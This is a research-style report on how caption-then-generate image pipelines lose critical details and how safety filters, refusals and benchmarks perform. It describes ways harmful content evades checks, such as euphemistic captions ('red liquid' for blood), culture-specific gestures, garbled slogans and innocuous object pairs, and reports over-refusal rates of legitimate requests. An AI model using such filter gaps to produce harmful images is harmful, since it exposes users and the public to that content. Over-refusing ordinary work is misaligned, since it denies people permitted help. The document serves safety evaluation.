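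Real captions also contain false statements about what is absent from an image. In one of Mollah and colleagues' examples, a car-park mirror reflects a row of vehicles, one of which has the word "COMMUTE" on its side. VILA-U described a single parked car and added that the image contained no discernible text. People rated that description poor. Comparing embeddings might have detected the wrong number of cars, but probably not the false claim about the text.

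Asking questions about an image is a better way to test whether something is missing. Sammani and colleagues recommend multimodal language models as judges because these models usually answer simple yes/no questions well. For example, the answer to "Is there a guard rail on this platform?" is yes for one picture and no for the other.

### When a model grades its own pictures

In SGU, the model that drew the picture also answers the questions about it. It might pick up cues in its own pictures that mean nothing to anyone else, which would inflate its score. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing models and having each answer questions about the other's pictures.

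| Who drew the pictures | Correct answers by the same model | Correct answers by its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 82.3% | 81.5% (UniWorld-V1) |
| UniWorld-V1 | 75.8% | 76.1% (Ovis-U1) |
| Show-o2 | 76.8% | 74.0% (BAGEL) |
| BAGEL | 76.8% | 79.8% (Show-o2) |
| OmniGen2 | 73.7% | 70.7% (Janus-Pro) |
| Janus-Pro | 67.2% | 73.0% (OmniGen2) |

In each pair, the model that did better on the original photographs also did better on both sets of generated pictures. Averaged over all six rows, the models scored about 0.4 points lower on their own pictures than their partners did. The differences therefore seem to come from skill at answering questions, with no sign that models benefit from having drawn the pictures. With 198 questions each, the tests could still have missed an advantage of a few points.

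This result is reassuring about questions with fixed answers, where generous grading isn't possible. It is much less informative about a model that has to judge whether its new picture is a faithful copy. Swapping models also won't reveal errors that both models miss, such as the loss of small print.

### What a safety-weighted score would need

Scores based on separate facts are the best starting point for measuring whether meaning survives. *UniCorn* (2026) introduces UniCycle, a 1,401-instance test in which a model draws a picture from an instruction and then answers questions about details the instruction required. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) breaks scenes into individual facts and checks whether a model's drawing and its understanding agree on each. Among the nine unified models it tested, doing well at drawing or at understanding did not guarantee that the two agreed.

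These tests don't weight a detail by the harm that losing it could cause. Researchers may choose weights for other reasons. *UniGame* (2025), for example, weights its image-reconstruction score at 0.6 and its prompt-following score at 0.4 to reflect how much test data each has.

For a safety-weighted score, people who know how the picture will be used would list its critical details before the test. If detail k has weight w_k, and c_k is 1 when the new picture gets it right and 0 otherwise, the score for one picture is:

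weighted score = Σ w_k c_k / Σ w_k

Suppose a lake photograph has 20 listed details, including a "no swimming" sign. The first new picture reproduces everything except the sign, and the second reproduces the sign but only 11 of the other 19 details. If every detail has equal weight, the first picture scores 95% and the second 60%. If the sign has a weight of 100 and every other detail a weight of 1, the first scores 16% and the second 93%. These weights would suit a safety leaflet, but an artist who wanted the photograph redrawn as a painting might give the sign no weight.

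Even in a weighted average, thousands of good pictures can outweigh one dangerous one, so testers should also report how often each critical detail was lost and use enough pictures to measure that rate. If a detail survives in all 400 test pictures, the true rate of loss could still be as high as about 0.75% (the upper end of a 95% interval, roughly 3 divided by the number of pictures). Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pictures with no losses.

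The original images should include similar scenes with and without signs, and clocks showing many times other than 10:10. Otherwise, details the generator adds by default could be mistaken for details preserved from the original. The questions need a "cannot tell" option so that a lucky guess about an illegible label doesn't count as a success.

Questions about the original's details can also miss things the generator added, such as a second sign by the lake that reads "Safe for children". Testers would have to list the instructions, warnings and hazards in the new picture as well, and check each against the original. A different model could do most of this work, but people should check a sample of its answers, including cases where it found nothing wrong.

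## Safety checks on the text and on the image, and what each can see

A product's safety checks look for forbidden content, such as sexual images or gore, and block it. They aren't designed to detect lost details, such as the lake's missing "no swimming" sign. Even for harmful content, each check can use only the information available at its point in the pipeline.

| Check | What it examines | What it can miss |
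|---|---|---|
| On the uploaded image | The original picture | What the user wants to do with it, and what the generator will add |
| On the caption or prompt (a prompt filter) | The words that the generator will receive | Anything the captioner left out, misnamed or described in harmless words |
| The model's own refusal | The request, and the picture if the model receives it | Harm that the model doesn't recognize before drawing |
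| On the finished image (an output filter) | The new picture | What the original showed, and what people will later say the new picture shows |

Some systems expand the caption into a longer prompt, as Whisk did. A check on the caption alone would miss the added words, so the prompt filter needs to examine the final prompt. A check that includes the image can still give it too little weight. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a study of image-editing systems, found that the systems' decisions depended more on the written instruction than on the risk in the picture.

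The image system that OpenAI documented in September 2026 has a language model screen each request first, and also checks the inputs and the finished picture. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes an additional check for a video generator, in which safety models examine captions of the finished scenes as well as the video frames.

OpenAI tested the image system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the Sunburst version of the generator, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The checks therefore blocked about 95% of the prompts that did not lead to a harmless picture. The figure was 99% for sexual content but only 78% for wrongdoing, perhaps because nudity is easier to recognize in a picture than help with a crime. OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may contain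 errors and that some categories are measured less precisely than others.

These prompts were deliberately difficult, so 1.09% is not the failure rate in everyday use. But according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which announced a newer version in November, people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At that volume, even one failure per million images would mean 4,000 failures a week.

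### How a caption carries harm on, removes it or hides it

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a bathroom sink full of blood. If the caption is "a sink full of blood", a prompt filter can block it, and if it doesn't, the generator will probably draw the blood. If the caption is "a dirty sink", the new picture probably won't show blood. The caption "a sink full of red liquid" could get past a word-based filter and still produce a picture much like the original.

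How often do captions of unsafe photographs sound harmless? Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, had LLaVA describe 1,000 unsafe photographs from each of three collections. NudeNet and a set gathered from web links contain nudity and sexual content, while SMID covers a broader range of unsafe scenes. Two language models then judged the captions, and a caption counted as harmful if either model flagged it. The test compared LLaVA's usual image encoder, CLIP, with three versions that researchers had retrained for safety:

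| Image encoder | NudeNet | Web links | SMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 58.6% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Safe-CLIP | 14.6% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 17.4% | 10.2% | 2.2% |
| ShieldCLIP | 12.5% | 6.2% | 2.5% |

Even with the original encoder, the judges passed 41% of the captions for NudeNet, 68% for the web links and 91% for SMID. Some of those captions may have been harmful in ways the judges missed, and some of the photographs may have been mild. Still, an operator who checked only captions would have accepted many unsafe uploads.

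ShieldCLIP changes the numbers that the language model receives about a picture. During training, each harmful picture v̄ has a harmless counterpart v that shows a similar scene. Let V be the encoder in training and V₀ a frozen copy of the original. Training then raises

cos(V(v̄), V₀(v))

so that the harmful picture's embedding moves toward the harmless one's. For harmless pictures, training instead keeps V close to V₀. The language model then describes something closer to the harmless scene.

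In Poppi and colleagues' sink example, LLaVA with the original encoder described a red liquid that appeared to be blood and suggested that someone had been injured. With ShieldCLIP, it described a sink filled with water and a black spoon floating on top. This is a good result for a service that only has to avoid gory pictures. But if a relative had sent the photograph to ask whether an elderly parent was all right, the new caption would conceal an emergency.

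The retrained encoder also makes a caption check less useful for detecting bad uploads. With ShieldCLIP, the judges passed 87.5% of the captions for NudeNet images and 97.5% for SMID images. An operator who needs to know what users are uploading therefore has to check the original photograph separately.

### When a harmless caption produces a harmful picture

Poppi and colleagues also built a large training set that shows how often text and picture disagree. A language model rewrote about 195,000 ordinary captions around harmful ideas, and two generators without the usual restrictions drew the results. Separate classifiers then labeled each caption and each picture:

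| | Harmless picture | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless caption | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Harmful caption | 30.5% | 52.3% |

A filter that relied on the caption labels would have passed about 14% of the harmful pictures (8.4 out of 60.7). For example, a harmless caption about an operating room can produce a disturbing picture of surgery. The filter would also have blocked many captions whose pictures were harmless, as a caption about fraud can produce an ordinary office scene.

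The exact shares are uncertain. When people reviewed 1,000 pairs, they agreed with 86% of the caption labels and 81% of the picture labels. If every disagreement were a labeling error, and errors in captions and pictures were independent, about 28% of pairs would have exactly one wrong label, so many of the mixed pairs could be mislabeled. The generators also produced harmful scenes unusually readily, so a mainstream product should turn fewer harmless captions into harmful pictures.

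### What a model can draw but not describe

A model that refuses a request has to recognize the problem before it draws anything. OpenAI measured the effect of such refusals when it launched GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, using conversations where outside testers had tried to bypass the safeguards. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system produced forbidden output in 4.5% of cases. Adding the chat model's refusals cut this to 2.9% but raised the share of acceptable requests that the system refused from 5.9% to 14.4%.

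A model may also be unable to accurately describe what it would draw. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. Claude Opus 4.1 made lists of requirements from the real posters and graded the drawings and descriptions against them, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements and the descriptions about 45%. One description gave Harry Potter a wand where the poster shows a sword.

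The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. Whenever an answer invented a character or object, the researchers added a requirement that it be absent. Only the descriptions contained such inventions, so these requirements counted only against them. But smaller errors, such as the wand, were also about five times as common in the descriptions, so the gap is real. The gap may not be typical of other models, since the Gemini and Grok models that Aerni and colleagues tried could not reproduce the posters at all.

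Aerni and colleagues found the same pattern in controlled experiments with two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They trained the models to draw 600 invented people from their names. The portraits were mostly accurate, but when the models had to choose a person's eye color, hair color, hairstyle or accessories from a list, they did barely better than the 20% or so expected from guessing. The training changed only the language part of each model, so the part that produced the wrong answers also held what the model had learned about the faces.

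In another experiment, the models learned made-up words for shapes, colors, positions and background patterns. They could draw new combinations of these words correctly, so memorizing whole pictures doesn't explain the result, but they still had trouble explaining the words. Janus-Pro put shapes in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, yet when asked what the position words meant, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The training paired the words only with pictures, so a model also trained on explanations might do better.

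In all these tests, the models described things from memory. A captioner has the picture in its input, so these error rates don't apply to its captions. The error rates matter for checks that run before an image is generated. Aerni and colleagues' safety experiment suggests that safeguards trained on text alone may not cover everything a model can draw. An output filter avoids this particular problem because it checks the picture itself.

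### What an output filter recognizes

Output filters differ in what they count as harmful. Poppi and colleagues checked the same pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two methods. One combined NudeNet, a nudity detector, with Q16, a classifier for disturbing content. The other was LlavaGuard, a language model that checks pictures against a written policy. For prompts about sexual content, NudeNet and Q16 together flagged 24.1% of the pictures, and LlavaGuard flagged 44.7%. For prompts about self-harm, NudeNet and Q16 flagged 40.0%, and LlavaGuard flagged 19.7%. A system's measured safety can therefore depend heavily on the classifier used.

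*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives examples of images that passed all the moderation systems it tested, and suggests that violence may receive less attention than sexual content. It also identifies text inside images as a weak point, because misspelled or distorted letters may prevent a filter from detecting the full meaning. Image generators often garble text, so a filter can miss a hateful slogan that people can still read.

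In other cases, the harm comes entirely from how the image is presented. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) gives the example of a generated protest scene, which is harmless with accurate information but harmful when posted as a photograph of a different event. An output filter that runs before anyone has written the post cannot catch this.

### Two filters in a row

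Since every check misses something, operators often use a prompt filter and an output filter together. The share of harmful requests that pass both is

P(pass both) = P(pass prompt filter) × P(pass output filter, given that the request passed the prompt filter)

Suppose each filter alone would stop 20 of 100 harmful requests. Their pass rates can be multiplied only if the filters' decisions are independent, in which case 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the requests pass both. If the filters stop the same 20 requests, 80% pass, and the output filter adds nothing. If they stop entirely different requests, only 60% pass.

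Jang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *CuRSE-Bench*, measured the separate and joint rates for five open generators. Their main prompts describe ordinary-looking scenes containing a gesture, symbol or custom that is offensive or threatening in one part of the world. At least one native speaker from the region confirmed that each prompt was harmful there. The control prompts describe harm that people anywhere would recognize. The shared prompt filter passed 98.9% of the culture-specific prompts and 92.1% of the controls. Multiplying these figures by each output filter's pass rate gives the predictions below:

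| Generator | Culture-specific, predicted | Culture-specific, measured | Controls, predicted | Controls, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| SDXL 0.9 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 M | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 LT | 94.0% | 94.4% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 96.1% | 96.1% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

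In four of the five systems, more control prompts passed both filters than predicted. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 M, the output filter passed 92.1% of all the controls but 94.6% of those that had passed the prompt filter, so the two filters caught some of the same prompts. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because all five systems used the same controls. The percentages are also consistent with there being only 140 controls, in which case the largest difference would be about three prompts.

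The close match for the culture-specific prompts doesn't show that the filters are independent either. The prompt filter stopped so few of them, apparently two out of 180, that there was almost nothing to overlap. More importantly, an average of 96.3% passed both filters.

Some output filters detect little besides sexual content. Jang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw one picture for every prompt in the full set, and its safety checker passed 99.2% of the culture-specific pictures and 96.9% of the controls. On an older set of harmful prompts, it passed 93.3% of the pictures overall but only 35.8% of those in the sexual category. These pass rates probably overstate the number of harmful pictures that got through, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old generator and may have failed to draw the offensive detail.

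Llama Guard 4, a safety model that Meta designed for conversations, did much better than the original prompt filter, blocking 54.4% of the full culture-specific set. If it replaced that filter and its decisions were independent of the output filters', about 44% of the culture-specific prompts would pass both Llama Guard and the output filters. Adding the output filters to the original prompt filter lowered the pass rate by less than three percentage points on average. All the test prompts were harmful, so the results don't show how many acceptable requests Llama Guard would also block.

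Llama Guard was weakest on religious offense, where it blocked only 37.1% of the culture-specific prompts. Knowledge of the region can help with such cases. Jang and colleagues had a language model rate the harm in each prompt from 0 to 10, with and without a description of the region's history and customs. The average for the culture-specific prompts was 7.74 with the description and 6.92 without it, while the average for the controls hardly changed. Information about the wrong region was worse than none, because it lowered the harm ratings. For the East Asian prompts, the average was 7.67 with information about East Asia, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with information about Europe.

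The model was told which kind of harm to look for, which probably helped it even without the regional description. A captioner usually gets no such hint, so it may describe a photograph of an offensive gesture as a smiling tourist with a raised hand. That caption would pass the prompt filter, and the generator could draw the gesture again.

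## What safety tests of whole systems have found

Testing filters separately doesn't show how often a complete product produces something harmful, because the model itself may refuse a request and one check may catch what another misses. Researchers measure this with safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases run on many systems and scored the same way. The four main benchmarks discussed here each test something similar to one part of a caption-then-generate pipeline, but none tests what happens when a harmful image is captioned and the generator receives only the caption.

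### The same harm through seven routes

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system's safety depends on the form of the request. It turned descriptions of 781 harmful pictures into four kinds of request each, and descriptions of 1,226 harmful texts into three kinds each, for a total of 6,802 requests. For example, if the target is a family photograph with a weapon in someone's hand, the text-to-image request describes the whole scene, while the editing request supplies an ordinary family photograph and asks for the weapon to be added. When a request has several parts, each part is meant to look harmless on its own.

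Three AI models judged the responses of 15 systems. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses for four of them:

| Input → output | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | BAGEL | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text → image | 26.4 | 44.0 | 66.8 | 55.8 |
| Image and text → image (editing) | 29.0 | 51.6 | 55.0 | 44.9 |
| Two images and text → image (composition) | 34.8 | 43.5 | not tested | 26.1 |
| Four requests in a row → image | 31.3 | 53.9 | 60.2 | 17.4 |
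| Text → text | 6.2 | 36.4 | 54.5 | 44.3 |
| Image → text | 5.5 | 26.5 | 46.1 | 32.8 |
| Image and text → text | 12.7 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 34.6 |

GPT-5 produced harmful images far more often than harmful text. The gap was smaller for Gemini, but that comparison used two different models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text.

A caption-then-generate pipeline joins the image-to-text route to the text-to-image route. UniSAFE tests the two with separate requests and never uses a model's text as the prompt for a picture. Its text-to-image results are more useful here because they suggest what would happen if a captioner described a harmful scene in full. A real captioner might leave out a key detail, such as a weapon, and the new picture would then probably be harmless. The results also suggest that replacing an image with words has no consistent effect on safety. GPT-5 produced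 fewer harmful pictures from text than from image editing or composition, while BAGEL produced more.

Some of the low harmful rates probably reflect a lack of skill. OmniGen2 had a lower harmful rate than GPT-5 for composition, even though GPT-5 refuses many requests and the open models generally draw whatever they can. OmniGen2 may have failed to combine the two pictures as requested.

Lee and colleagues argue that more capable models are less safe, but their evidence for image generation is weak. They report a correlation of 0.53 between image-generation ability and harmful output across four models, which seems to use only the text-to-image results. When the results are averaged over all the image tasks each model supports, the correlation is about −0.28.

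### A harmful picture with a harmless instruction

UniSAFE's editing task starts with harmless pictures, while EditSafetyBench, the benchmark in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, also includes pictures that are harmful from the start. It pairs each of 660 images with the same nine instructions, for 5,940 pairs. Half the images are safe and half unsafe, spread evenly over 11 risk categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. Three instructions are neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three ask the system to reduce a risk, for instance by blurring sensitive details, and three ask for something harmful. Because every image gets the same instructions, any difference in how a system treats safe and unsafe images must come from the images themselves.

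The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, which refused these shares of requests:

| Instruction | Image | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Safe | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Neutral | Unsafe | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Risk-reducing | Safe | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Risk-reducing | Unsafe | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Harmful | Safe | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Harmful | Unsafe | 87.3% | 81.7% |

Overall, Gemini refused 87.1% of harmful instructions and GPT refused 81.6%. When the instruction was harmful, the image made almost no difference. Alibaba's online Qwen editor blocked 7.2% of harmful instructions, and a related Qwen model that the researchers ran themselves blocked none.

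The systems were much less likely to edit sexual images than most other kinds. GPT carried out 14.8% of all requested edits to unsafe sexual images, compared with 70.4% for unsafe political ones. Individual words in an instruction may also affect whether it is refused. GPT refused one harmful instruction every time but carried out another 33% of the time, although OpenAI's moderation tool gave the two texts the same score.

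Allowing a neutral edit to an unsafe image, such as brightening a violent photograph, isn't always a safety failure, because the edit may create no new harm. But refusing could stop someone from improving the picture in order to spread it. EditSafetyBench records only whether the system allowed the request, so it can't show whether the edited picture was harmful.

The editor in these tests receives the picture and the instruction together. In a caption-then-generate pipeline, the first instruction is usually neutral, such as "describe this image", so a system that responded as the editor did would accept most unsafe uploads. But the caption then puts the harm into words, and these systems respond much more strongly to harm in text than in pictures. Such a system might accept a photograph of a man in a pool of blood but reject a caption describing it. This could make the pipeline safer than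 the editor, unless the caption sounds harmless. In two of the three collections that Poppi and colleagues tested, most of LLaVA's captions of unsafe photographs sounded harmless.

Models that answer questions about images have different weaknesses. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks. JanusFlow, a small open model, answered safely in 50.5% of cases when both the image and the question were harmful, but in only 19.3% when the question was harmless. Gemini 2.5 answered safely slightly more often when the question was harmless (92.1%) than when both were harmful (87.9%).

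### Ordinary things that are harmful together

A picture of ordinary things can also be harmful. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, studied 51 pairs of things that are harmless separately but can suggest hatred, violence or drug use when they appear together. Their benchmark, TwoHamsters, has 5,851 text prompts that combine such pairs, plus smaller sets for fusing two images and for editing one.

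A generator can avoid the harmful picture by refusing, by drawing the two things in a harmless way, or by failing to draw one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two defense rates:

defense rate = 1 − (harmful pictures showing both things) / (all prompts)

conditional defense rate = 1 − (harmful pictures showing both things) / (all pictures showing both things)

Both rates measure how often a system avoids making the harmful picture, not how often a filter detects one. If a is the share of prompts that lead to a picture with both things, the two are connected by:

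defense rate = 1 − a × (1 − conditional defense rate)

The results for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, with 510 test cases for each method, show why the second rate matters:

| Method | Both things appear | Defense rate | Conditional defense rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 87.8% | 16.0% | 4.2% |
| Fusing two images | 86.5% | 33.2% | 22.8% |
| Editing an image | 41.2% | 69.9% | 26.9% |

Editing's defense rate, by far the highest, overstates its safety. Most edited pictures didn't show both things, so the rate would have been about 61% even with a conditional defense rate of 4.2%.

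Among the text-only generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a defense rate of 58.5% and FLUX.1 only 1.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generators become more vulnerable to this problem as they get better at following prompts. The general trend supports this conclusion, but FLUX.1's low rate partly reflects how the test was designed. The researchers dropped prompts when FLUX.1's pictures did not show the intended things, and human reviewers then checked the same pictures for the intended harm.

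Zhang and colleagues separately measured recall, the share of harmful examples that a filter flags. Stable Diffusion's safety filter flagged none of the harmful combinations, LlavaGuard flagged 46.9%, and Q16 flagged 52.9%. A prompt filter called NSFW-T reached 83.1%, or 92.1% together with Q16. But the combined filter also flagged about 35% of the harmless examples, judging by its published precision and the fact that about 92% of the test examples were harmful. Retraining helped one image detector, which then found 90.6% of harmful pictures when it had seen the same pairs in training, but only 68.3% when the pairs were new.

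In a caption-then-generate pipeline, a photograph with such a combination could produce a caption that names both things. The generator would then receive something like a TwoHamsters text prompt. All three systems that Zhang and colleagues tested with both images and text had their lowest conditional defense rate on these prompts. A product like Whisk could also create a new combination by merging the captions of two harmless uploads. However, the TwoHamsters prompts were written to bring out the harmful meaning, and a plain caption may do so less often. A caption may also leave out one of the two things, which would usually remove the harm.

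### A danger visible only in the picture and text together

A question can be harmless on its own but dangerous when paired with a particular picture. For example, someone might upload the workshop photograph, point to the bottle with the warning label and ask how much of it to drink. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models detect such risks. The models answer in text, so the benchmark covers understanding but not image generation.

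CSR-Bench has 7,405 image-text pairs. Of these, 1,087 test safety, 296 test whether models refuse harmless requests, 378 test whether they judge people by their appearance, and 5,644 test whether they get facts about the picture right, mostly with misleading text added. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest safety score, 70.3%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 66.6%. Gemini 3 Pro handled 82.9% of cases with a hidden hazard correctly, but only 40.5% of those where a helpful answer could enable someone to do harm.

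Liu and colleagues also made a text-only version of the safety cases. A Gemini model combined each picture and question into one sentence, and the tested models answered that sentence without seeing the picture. Twelve of the 13 models with published comparisons gave safer answers to the sentence than to the original picture and question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 54.9% with the picture and about 63.2% with the sentence.

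This is the closest any of the four benchmarks comes to a caption handover, and it suggests that putting a danger into words can make it easier to notice. But the rewriting model was given both the picture and the question, so it could mention the detail that made the question dangerous. A captioner told only to describe the workshop isn't told that anyone wants to drink from the bottle, and may leave out the label. The text-only scores therefore suggest what captions could achieve when written with the question in view, rather than what ordinary captions achieve.

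Gemini 3 Pro answered 62.4% of factual questions correctly without misleading text and 45.2% after the researchers added invented "common knowledge". In a system that combines a caption with the user's wishes, a false remark from the user could affect the generator's prompt in a similar way, even if the caption was accurate.

### Who decides what is harmful

AI models do most of the judging. Lee and colleagues averaged the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On a sample of responses, the average severity ratings correlated strongly (0.962) with those of three people, although all three AI judges belong to model families that were also in the test. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5-nano alone, while Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the two things and the harmful meaning. EditSafetyBench only records what the system allowed, so it hardly needs a judge.

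The information given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. Peng and colleagues had a model judge edited images with and without a summary of the harmful request. The model agreed with people in 93.0% of cases when it had the summary and 79.9% when it didn't. Some edits were so small that the picture alone didn't reveal their purpose.

Changing the judge can change the results a lot. When Peng and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter judge with a 235-billion-parameter one, the share of the same responses labeled unsafe in context rose from 23.3% to 31.2%. A difference of a few percentage points between benchmarks with different judges therefore means very little.

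Lee and colleagues found that, for most unified models, the model's verdicts on its own responses matched the outside judges' only about 60% of the time, so asking a model to judge its own output is not a reliable safeguard.

The definition of harm is also a problem. Peng and colleagues count a graphic description of wounds as unsafe even when the user has asked for an objective description of a medical rescue. That may suit a general chatbot, but a captioner would fail this test for reporting the bleeding and pass for writing "people helping a man on the ground", even if a doctor needed to know about the bleeding.

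### How the tests count refusals

A model can score well on safety by refusing everything. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the open model Chameleon was safe in 99.3% of cases but had the lowest usefulness score on ordinary questions about images. CSR-Bench shows a similar trade-off. Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest on safety but responded properly to only 63.1% of harmless requests that contained alarming words or themes. Ovis2.5-9B responded properly to 90.0% of those requests but scored 36.2% on safety. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to doing well on both, with 93.4% on the harmless requests.

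EditSafetyBench reports that Gemini wrongly blocked 14.0% of harmless edits and GPT blocked 11.5%. These rates include requests to blur or hide something in an unsafe image, and each system refused about one in five of those. For safe images alone, the table of refusals gives about 10.9% and 7.0%. On 200 everyday images unrelated to the risk categories, the rates were 3.6% and 0.7%. A captioning service would probably refuse few holiday photographs, but it might refuse many more of the photographs submitted by a nurse, a crime reporter or a safety inspector.

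A system's average severity score can depend on how it avoids harm, as well as on how much harm it produces. UniSAFE scores a refusal 0, a harmless response 1, and a harmful one 2 or 3. For image composition, GPT-5 produced harmful pictures more often than OmniGen2, but its average severity was lower, 1.27 against 1.43, because its many refusals scored 0 while OmniGen2's harmless pictures scored 1. A pipeline that turned every violent photograph into a harmless landscape would average 1, which is worse than the 0 for a system that refused every request, although neither would have produced any harm.

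The conditional defense rate in TwoHamsters has the opposite problem, because it gives refusals too little credit. A refused request produces no picture, so it is left out of the calculation instead of counted as a success. Suppose 100 requests would all produce pictures with both things, 90 of them harmful. If the system refuses 50 of the harmful requests, its defense rate rises from 10% to 60%, but its conditional defense rate rises only to 20%. For a commercial system that refuses some requests before drawing anything, the conditional rate measures the safety of the pictures that get through rather than the safety of the whole product.

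### How quickly results go out of date

The systems in these studies are already old. EditSafetyBench, for example, tested GPT Image 1 Mini, but OpenAI had reached Images 2.6 by November 2026. A company can also change its filters without changing the model's name, so even a test of a current model can quickly go out of date.

Newer versions of a model can be less safe than older ones. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 harmful prompts to four models and later to their successors. People rated the text responses more than 82,000 times. GPT-4o produced harmful content for 6.7% of the prompts with images, and GPT-5 for 27.4%. Claude's rate rose from under 3% with version 3.5 to about 19% with version 4.5. The rate for Mistral's Pixtral models fell from 72% to 50% but remained the highest.

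The size of these changes is uncertain. Ford and colleagues' summary gives an overall rise of 8% for GPT, but their separate rates with and without images each imply a rise of about 21 percentage points. The group of raters also changed between the two rounds. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, which may explain much of the increase. Still, a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next, and a pipeline has at least two models that its operator or supplier can replace.

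### No published test of the full chain

Searches of research preprints found no test that captions harmful or safety-critical images, generates new images from the captions alone and scores those new images for harm. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

Poppi and colleagues came closest. They tested captions of unsafe photographs and pictures from unsafe prompts, but they didn't feed the captions to the generator. It is tempting to join the two halves with arithmetic, starting from the 58.6% of NudeNet captions that their judges flagged with the original encoder. In their training set, about 63% of harmful captions and 49% of harmless ones came with a harmful picture. Together these figures would give

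0.586 × 0.63 + 0.414 × 0.49 ≈ 0.57

so 57% of the photographs would lead to a harmful new picture. But this estimate is worthless, because a language model wrote all the training captions, even the harmless ones, around harmful ideas. A real captioner's harmless caption, such as "a woman on a sofa", would probably lead to a harmful picture much less often.

Existing benchmarks leave an even larger gap for safety-critical images, because they mostly look for harm that a system creates or helps with. If a pipeline turned a photograph of a platform with no guard rail into a picture of one with a rail, an output judge would flag nothing, and a pipeline that removed every sign of danger could get an excellent score on a conventional safety test. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, include "sanitization" among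 the harms that can arise when a user's input doesn't fit the designer's goals or the model's own tendencies. They also point out that well-meant safety measures can cause harm.

A test of the full chain would need both harmful images and harmless ones with critical details, such as warning signs and missing guard rails. For each image, the testers would keep the caption, the final prompt, every filter decision and several new pictures. They would then judge separately whether each new picture is harmful and whether it keeps the details that matter for its intended use. Giving the same originals to a generator that takes images directly as input would show how much of the problem comes from the caption.

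## Documented cases in consumer products

Image products have produced many odd, offensive or misleading pictures in public, though the accounts collected here record no injury or financial loss from one. Most of the well-known cases don't involve a caption-then-generate pipeline, so their lessons depend on what the generator received:

| Case | What the generator received | How well established |
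|---|---|---|
| Whisk, 2024–2026 | A prompt that Gemini wrote from captions | Google confirmed it |
| ChatGPT with DALL·E 3, from 2023 | A prompt that ChatGPT wrote | OpenAI confirmed it |
| Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024 | A prompt, perhaps with added words | Google confirmed tuning but not the method |
| ChatGPT replica chains, spring 2025 | The previous picture and some text | Very likely, from OpenAI's description of the model |
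| "Restored" photographs, 2026 | A blank picture, or no picture | Unknown beyond what users saw |

Whisk is the clearest case of a consumer product that captions an image and generates a new one from the caption. Google kept this method when it opened Whisk to more than 100 further countries in February 2025 (Google, 2025). Iljic and Brichtova explained that Whisk extracts "only a few key characteristics" from an image, and presented this as an advantage for remixing. The Google Labs help page warned that elements might disappear. These pages confirm that details and skin tones could change, but they give no rates and describe no complaints. The lack of recorded harm is weak evidence of safety, because a user who lost an important detail might never learn that a caption had left it out.

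### ChatGPT rewrites the prompt

ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts for DALL·E 3. OpenAI had it remove the names of public figures, describe branded objects in generic terms and add traits to people whose appearance the user had left open. OpenAI used the added traits to counteract the generator's default, after an early trial in which the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female.

The rewriting sometimes changed more than it should have. In one of OpenAI's examples, a scene about tiny potato kings gained a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the park as well as the man. A trait could also spread from one person to another. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him looked Asian too, although the prompt didn't give her ethnicity,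 but this didn't happen when the word was "African".

By launch, OpenAI had tested versions of the prompt rewriting that scored higher than the one it released. It scored each version on how well the resulting prompts met its goals, and the scores are useful only for comparing versions. The untuned version scored 60.8 and the released version scored 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI left that step out after weighing speed and user experience.

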